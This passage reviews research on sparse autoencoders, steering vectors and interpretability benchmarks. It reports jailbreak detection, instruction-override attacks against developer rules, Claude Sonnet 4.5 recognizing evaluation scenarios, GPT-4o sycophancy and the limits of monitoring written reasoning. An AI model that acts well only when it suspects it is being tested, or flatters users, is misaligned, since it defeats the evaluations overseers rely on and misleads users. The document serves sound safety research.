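Their scoring differed in two ways. They used another model as judge, and they averaged each type of points over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean. Averaging first never lowers a score and often raises it. For example, if one answer gets 2, 2 and 0 points and another gets 0, 2 and 2, both get 0 when scored separately, but averaging first gives 1, 2 and 1, and a score of 1.2.

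The filter also removes concepts from the average. The filtered SAE scored 0.470, above ReFT-r1's 0.401 at the same layer, but the SAE figure covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the ReFT-r1 figure covers all 500. The filter doesn't help a user who needs one of the missing concepts. Prompting scored 1.072 at that layer, more than twice the filtered SAE's score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the SAE feature labels with user-assigned topic tags, such as "baseball", from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched each feature to the tag that best predicted when it was active, then used the matched features to steer Gemma-2-9B at two layers. On several forums, the SAEs performed about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, but worse than prompting.

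These are best-case results, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the 50 best feature-label pairs from each forum. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than the old ones, probably because the topics were simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run it on their own concepts and instead used its published score on AxBench's concepts for comparison.

They also say that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each pair. But AxBench's paper reports choosing the strength separately for every concept. The better labels are a more convincing explanation for the gain. Steering got only slightly worse when they left out Arad's output score, one of their filters.

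They raise a further doubt about the judge, which sometimes gave no points for the concept when the text was clearly about the label or something close to it. In a small trial, students tended to be more generous than the judge on some of the scores, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

Both replies give strong evidence that SAE features can steer models. But the SAEs improved most where researchers selected the features or concepts in advance, and they didn't perform as well as prompting in either reply.

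### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs, reported its own disappointing results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors to recognize harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They then tested the detectors on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. They expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar cases because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

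Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, AUROC on unfamiliar data fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. This comparison doesn't depend on feature labels or on how many features a detector may use, so neither defence against AxBench applies.

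The team decided to give SAE research lower priority. It cited AxBench among several parallel studies that also found little benefit, and said that no single negative result would have been enough. It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader change in the team's work, away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods it can test on practical tasks.

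### Training better steering vectors

Potts's group also tried to improve on AxBench's results. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) blamed the usual way of training a steering vector, which only makes responses with the concept more likely. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept the more likely of the two, while removing its direction from the activations makes the other response more likely. RePS also drops an earlier method's restriction that kept the steered model close to the original, since steering often aims to produce text that the original model would be very unlikely to generate.

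| Model and layer | Prompting | Steering vector, usual training | Steering vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

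The Gemma 3 tests used a smaller set of 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so their scores are not comparable with the others. RePS beats the usual training in every row, but it beats prompting only in the first. On the two largest models, the gain from RePS is small. LoReFT, which had been the best activation-editing method in AxBench, scored only 0.651 and 0.436 on those models with RePS.

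At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, AxBench's supervised steering vector scored 0.072, while a vector with the same basic training goal scored 0.663 in the new study's column for the usual training. That study varied the vector's strength during training and ran 72 trials to find good settings for each method. A low AxBench score can therefore come from a poor implementation of a good idea, and the same might be true of SAEs.

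Steering vectors had a clearer advantage when users tried to override instructions. The researchers took 20 rules that a developer might set and had users tell the model to ignore them. On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector scored 0.870 for suppressing the forbidden behaviour, compared with 0.427 for a written instruction placed before the user's message. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. Without such attacks, written instructions were better at suppressing concepts on every model. AxBench's main scores don't measure this resistance to attacks, which gives developers who expect hostile users a reason to edit activations.

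### Concepts that nobody has named

AxBench starts by giving every method a concept. DiffMean, probes and ReFT-r1 need texts with and without that concept, and prompting needs its name. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this requirement. An SAE produces its features before anyone has decided what to look for. This difference matters to an auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model but doesn't know what, though not to a developer who wants a model to mention baseball.

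To test this use, researchers could plant an unusual behaviour in a model, or a flaw in a dataset, and measure how often people find it with each tool. AxBench has no such task. The DeepMind team found a small real example while preparing its data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by detecting questions. The team corrected the data before its final comparison, so the linear probes' near-perfect results were partly due to the SAEs.

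It is less clear whether the SAEs were necessary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, reports that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data. For example, a researcher can read the texts that a linear probe rates highest. But someone still has to choose what to train the probe on, and both studies were about finding flaws in labelled datasets. None of these benchmarks measures the harder problem of finding an unexpected concept inside a model with no labels to start from.

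## What Potts argues about sparse autoencoders and the uses of interpretability

Potts makes his fullest case against SAEs in *Methodological disaster zone*, the annotated rap lyrics that supplied the arithmetic example of a swap. He wrote the song in June 2026 as a joking answer to Jørgensen and Hansen's defence of SAEs, and published it with long annotations that July. One verse attacks SAEs, and the other attacks causal methods, including his own. The annotations are serious, but they are mostly arguments and personal observations, with few new measurements.

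### Objections to the method

Potts argues that an SAE's two aims, accuracy and sparsity, conflict, because limiting it to fewer features makes the result more readable but loses more of the original activation. Researchers can measure this loss, for example by putting the reconstruction back into the network and checking how much the network's behaviour changes. But he thinks they usually give more weight to whether the features look meaningful.

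Even a perfect reconstruction would not show which features are the real ones. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for legal text, active at strength 2 on both contracts and court rulings. Another has two features that point in the same direction, one active at strength 2 only on contracts and the other at strength 2 only on rulings. Their reconstructions are identical and their features are equally sparse, so they score the same on the training objective. Yet a researcher would conclude from the first that the network has a general concept of legal text, and from the second that it has two narrower concepts. Potts accepts that under some conditions only one dictionary fits, but thinks real networks are unlikely to meet them.

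He also doubts that SAEs discover concepts without human guidance, which is their main selling point. If the features researchers expect don't appear, they adjust the set-up and train again, which Potts regards as an informal kind of supervision. They also choose the training data, and he cites a 2024 study by Makelov and others in which SAEs trained on data for a particular task did better on that task than general-purpose SAEs.

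Researchers fix the size of the dictionary in advance, and nobody has shown which concepts it will include. When a concept is missing, they can't tell whether the network lacks it or the SAE missed it. Many concepts may be missing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

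Looking for the missing concepts means training another SAE, which is expensive. Potts estimates what it would cost to train the Gemma Scope SAEs again. Google DeepMind reported using over 20% of the computation that went into GPT-3, and he assumes chips that carry out 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice:

- 20% of 3.14 × 10²³ operations is about 6.3 × 10²².
- At 10¹⁴ operations per second, that takes 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 175,000 chip-hours.
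- At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, the cost is $210,000 to $350,000.

This leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models and storing about 20 pebibytes of their activations. Potts says that for many purposes it would be cheaper to train thousands or even millions of small supervised models than one large SAE. But his figure covers the whole Gemma Scope collection, which anyone can now use without paying to train it again. The objection is stronger for researchers who study other models or need a concept the collection lacks.

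### Labels written by a language model

Potts points out that any guarantees the mathematics of SAEs provides don't extend to the feature labels, because a language model writes those. In 2023, his group tested such labels for individual neurons. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to describe what activates each of 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 on Bills and colleagues' own measure of quality.

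They first checked whether each neuron responded to everything that fitted its description, and to nothing else. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the test words and phrases that fitted its description. Only 50% of the test words and phrases that it responded to fitted the description. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

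The original scores missed such errors because each was based on only ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might respond to "2000" but not "2001", yet have the label "years 2000 and 2001". A text containing "2001" would expose the mistake, but if one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

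Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as described. For instance, with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the values of neurons described as representing years or numbers with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, swapping the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions had about as much effect as swapping random ones, though descriptions involving numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had far larger effects, so it was possible to find neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones did.

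The descriptions were also often vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and one read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggested that explanations might be better written in a programming language, which a causal model provides.

This is good evidence against trusting the labels written in 2023, but it concerns GPT-2 XL's neurons, not SAE features, and newer models may write better labels. AxBench provides more direct evidence about SAEs. It found that choosing features using labelled examples, instead of the features' own labels, greatly improved detection.

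### How the field took up SAEs and dropped them

According to Potts, people equated interpretability with SAEs from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. He says talking to them was like discussing carpentry with someone and then discovering that they meant hammers. He thinks the turning point was Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model in which researchers amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made it keep bringing up the bridge. Anthropic had not compared this method with prompting the model to talk about the bridge. In August 2024, Potts wrote on Twitter that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature because they had no record of empirical success.

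Potts attributes the enthusiasm for SAEs partly to the link between SAE research and LessWrong, a forum whose members value Bayesian reasoning and worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Bayesian reasoning can justify investing in an idea before there is much evidence for it, if the theoretical case is strong enough. Potts thinks the case for SAEs was too weak for that, and that a good Bayesian would have backed a range of methods. He adds that negative results had little influence until prominent SAE researchers began to report them, and that opinion then turned too far against SAEs.

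Potts was competing with SAE researchers for attention, so this is not a neutral history. But Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's team, supports part of it. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It now thought it should have tested them on practical tasks, because nobody knew how a somewhat lower reconstruction error affected their usefulness. The team's views changed less sharply than the swing Potts describes. It still thought SAEs were useful for exploration, but not useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

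### Benchmarks and free exploration

Chris Olah, whose team at Anthropic did much to popularize SAEs, had argued against relying on benchmarks too early. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn describe interpretability as a young science without agreed concepts or measures. They think researchers should spend much of their time looking closely at examples, because a single number can hide most of what matters. In Anscombe's quartet, for instance, four datasets have the same averages and correlations but very different graphs. Precise measurement also doesn't help if researchers are measuring the wrong thing. In Olah and Jermyn's own work on SAEs, one change to the training looked promising in the summary statistics until they inspected the features.

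They guard against self-deception by looking for patterns too intricate to come from noise or the instrument. Robert Hooke didn't need a statistical test to know that the cells he saw through a microscope were real.

Potts sympathizes but is wary. He began his career in theoretical linguistics, which he says still works this way. A running joke in that field is that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still only a "program" after more than 30 years. Without benchmarks, he argues, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while outsiders must constantly justify their assumptions. His group built AxBench in a few months with little money, and he suggests that Anthropic could afford to make a new version every week as ideas change. He admits to some sour grapes, since he thinks researchers outside the big companies usually need a good benchmark result to get noticed.

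The history of AxBench gives both sides some support. The benchmark brought wide attention to DiffMean, a very simple method. But it also gave supervised steering vectors a near-zero score, and anyone who relied on that score would have dismissed an idea that later worked well with better training.

### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's post went further than Potts in tying research to measurable tasks. Instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, Nanda's team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, picks a task on current models that stands in for that problem, and tries simple methods such as prompting before complicated ones. The team gives several reasons for the change:

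- Current models show behaviour worth studying for safety, such as recognizing that they are being tested.
- Reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress, and SAEs' reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away.
- Most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps.
- The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and possibly much sooner.

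Nanda had already lowered his ambitions by July 2025, when he recorded a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He hoped that picking up most of a model's concepts most of the time would be useful, as long as other techniques filled the gaps.

Potts finds the change hard to judge. He notes that the researchers gave an extremely ambitious goal only about four years, when it might take 40 or even 400. But he agrees that if the aim is safety, smaller, nearer-term successes make more sense. He regrets that the post made people he knows more sceptical of interpretability as a whole.

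One reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a deeper objection: important discoveries often come from curiosity, and Newton or Darwin could not have planned for the effects of their work. Another reader replied that most progress comes from modest steps. The disagreement is largely about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it within a few years has good reason to prefer methods that work now, while someone who thinks it is decades away can wait for a theory.

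### Against causal methods, and a return to sparse ones

Potts also has practical complaints about his own side's methods. Researchers often don't know where in a network a variable might be, so they try the swap almost everywhere, which makes a chance match more likely. They also need carefully paired inputs. The inner sum is easy to swap between 2 × (3 + 5) and 3 × (2 + 1), but it is less clear what to do with (1 + 2) × (3 + 5), which has two sums. By leaving out such cases, researchers may favour the hypothesis they are testing. SAEs avoid this problem because they don't need pairs.

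Potts concludes that sorting methods into causal and non-causal ones is unproductive. Researchers can steer a model with a probe's direction or with an SAE feature. The important question is which conclusions each way of using a method supports.

His own group has since used a sparse method. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate what a component of the network computes, while an SAE rebuilds a single activation. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), Hu, Ward and colleagues, including Potts, compared a mathematics model with a version trained further to reason at length. They trained transcoders to imitate only the difference between the two models' MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every position separately. When they added these transcoders to the original model's MLPs and took the remaining parts from the reasoning model, the combined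 model typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added.

A language model classified a sample of the features, and labelled only 8.6% as reasoning behaviour. About 37% responded to technical content such as mathematics or code, and 48% looked like ordinary language features. Hu and colleagues then traced the use of words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features cut the length of answers by more than half, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened answers, but slightly reduced accuracy.

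The study assumes that a sparse imitation can be faithful enough to explain the original model, which Potts questions in his annotations. It also uses the kind of automatic labels that his group had criticized. But the researchers tested the "wait" features by removing them, including from the original model, so their main finding doesn't depend on the labels.

The transcoders may not have been much easier to interpret than the network's own neurons. In a test of how accurately written descriptions predict activity, using the texts that activated each feature or neuron most strongly, the features scored 0.82–0.84 and the neurons scored 0.80. Potts has suggested that the MLPs in modern language models already resemble SAEs, which would reduce the need for a separate SAE. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise"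 in its subtitle.

### Answers to sceptics

Potts had defended interpretability as a whole a year before the song, in the essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He wrote it for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organized in August 2025, and gave an extended version as a talk that November.

Some sceptics think that the best models will always be too complex to explain. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't settle the matter, because engineers design the training process but not the solution it finds. This is why Amodei describes AI systems as grown more than built.

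Others say that AI is an engineering field and can do without theory. Potts answers that this is like saying structural engineers don't need models of wind. He also offers several counterexamples to the complaint that interpretability has not improved models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of analysing image classifiers to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, helped researchers design alternatives to the standard architecture.

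Potts also includes among his examples the less formal analysis that led to better ways of representing word order. He uses it to answer the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts points out that scaling up the old way of representing word order would not have produced models that can read very long texts. The examples show that studying networks is useful, but they are weaker evidence for the usefulness of the specialized tools that sceptics usually have in mind, such as SAEs and DAS.

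Potts also values interpretability for what it offers linguistics and cognitive science. In 2020 he wrote an article on whether language models could understand language, and in 2022 he gave a talk on whether a model that learns only from patterns in its data could connect language to the world. The title of a March 2023 podcast appearance sums up his view as "moving towards understanding, large gaps to be resolved". His later work on how models function internally is relevant to the same question. In his 2026 annotations, he says that swaps often reveal extensive modular structure in modern models, and he thinks this structure explains how they solve very hard generalization problems.

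### The missing safety success

The objection Potts found hardest to answer in 2025 was that interpretability was not making AI safer. He granted that the safety gains so far seemed to come mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. His example was an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in April 2025. As far as the public knew, analysis of the model's internals had not helped anyone foresee or fix the problem.

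OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) supports this, but it also describes a failure of behavioural tests. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It noticed the problem within days, changed the model's standing instructions and then restored the previous version.

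Potts asked himself what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would start with a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing, in which large, diverse teams of people and AI systems try to expose weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, to support those tests and to prepare for the time when they stop being enough, which he considers inevitable. He ended with four recommendations for the field:

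- Do deeper theoretical work.
- Analyse phenomena that people really care about.
- Produce more concrete improvements to models.
- Depend less on AI safety as a purpose.

Amodei had made a similar admission earlier in 2025, writing that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value", but he was more optimistic about closing it. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The result was promising, although it came from a practice run.

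A better example appeared the month after Potts's essay. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it was probably being tested. Using an SAE, the researchers found that, during training, features for fake or fictional content had become more active on such tests. They then suppressed ten SAE features and four directions made by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt.

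When some of these directions were suppressed, the model misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing random features produced no misconduct, so the effect depended on which directions were suppressed. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any intervention. In another set of tests, about financial crimes, the suppression had no effect on misconduct.

Google DeepMind sees this as interpretability researchers repairing a broken safety test. It adds that the best steering direction came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did no better. In its post, Google DeepMind describes the model as deliberately choosing ethical actions to pass. Anthropic is more cautious. It notes that awareness of a test might just remind the model of its principles, and that the steering directions Anthropic used might mix test awareness with other concepts. Even so, the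 analysis showed that the model got a perfect score partly because it recognized the tests, which no one could have learned from the score alone.

In 2026 Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers chose concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour in advance, used contrasting examples to find matching features, and flagged training episodes in which those features were unusually active. In one episode, a feature labelled as guilt over wrongdoing became active when the model emptied some files it was supposed to delete. The model did this because a bug had left it without the deletion tool. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems it found through this monitoring.

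This comes close to the kind of success that Potts said was missing. It also shows that Anthropic had not abandoned SAEs in 2025, although Potts suggests that it seemed to have done so. It fits his point about supervision, since people chose the concepts and used examples to select the features. But Anthropic's description of the monitoring doesn't compare it with a simpler method, such as linear probes or having another model read the same episodes, so it doesn't show that the SAE was necessary.

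### Written reasoning and internal states

Many developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. In July 2026 Potts called this a useful safety tool, and perhaps a critical one for the time being, but warned against depending on it. Written reasoning became popular because it improves models' performance, and he expects developers to put performance first if it ever conflicts with transparency. Models also do much computation that never appears in the text, and research has shown that the reasons they write down are not always the real causes of their answers.

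Potts therefore thinks that reliable monitoring will require understanding models' internal states. He admits that this is a convenient conclusion for an interpretability researcher, and he isn't very confident that existing tools will be good enough.
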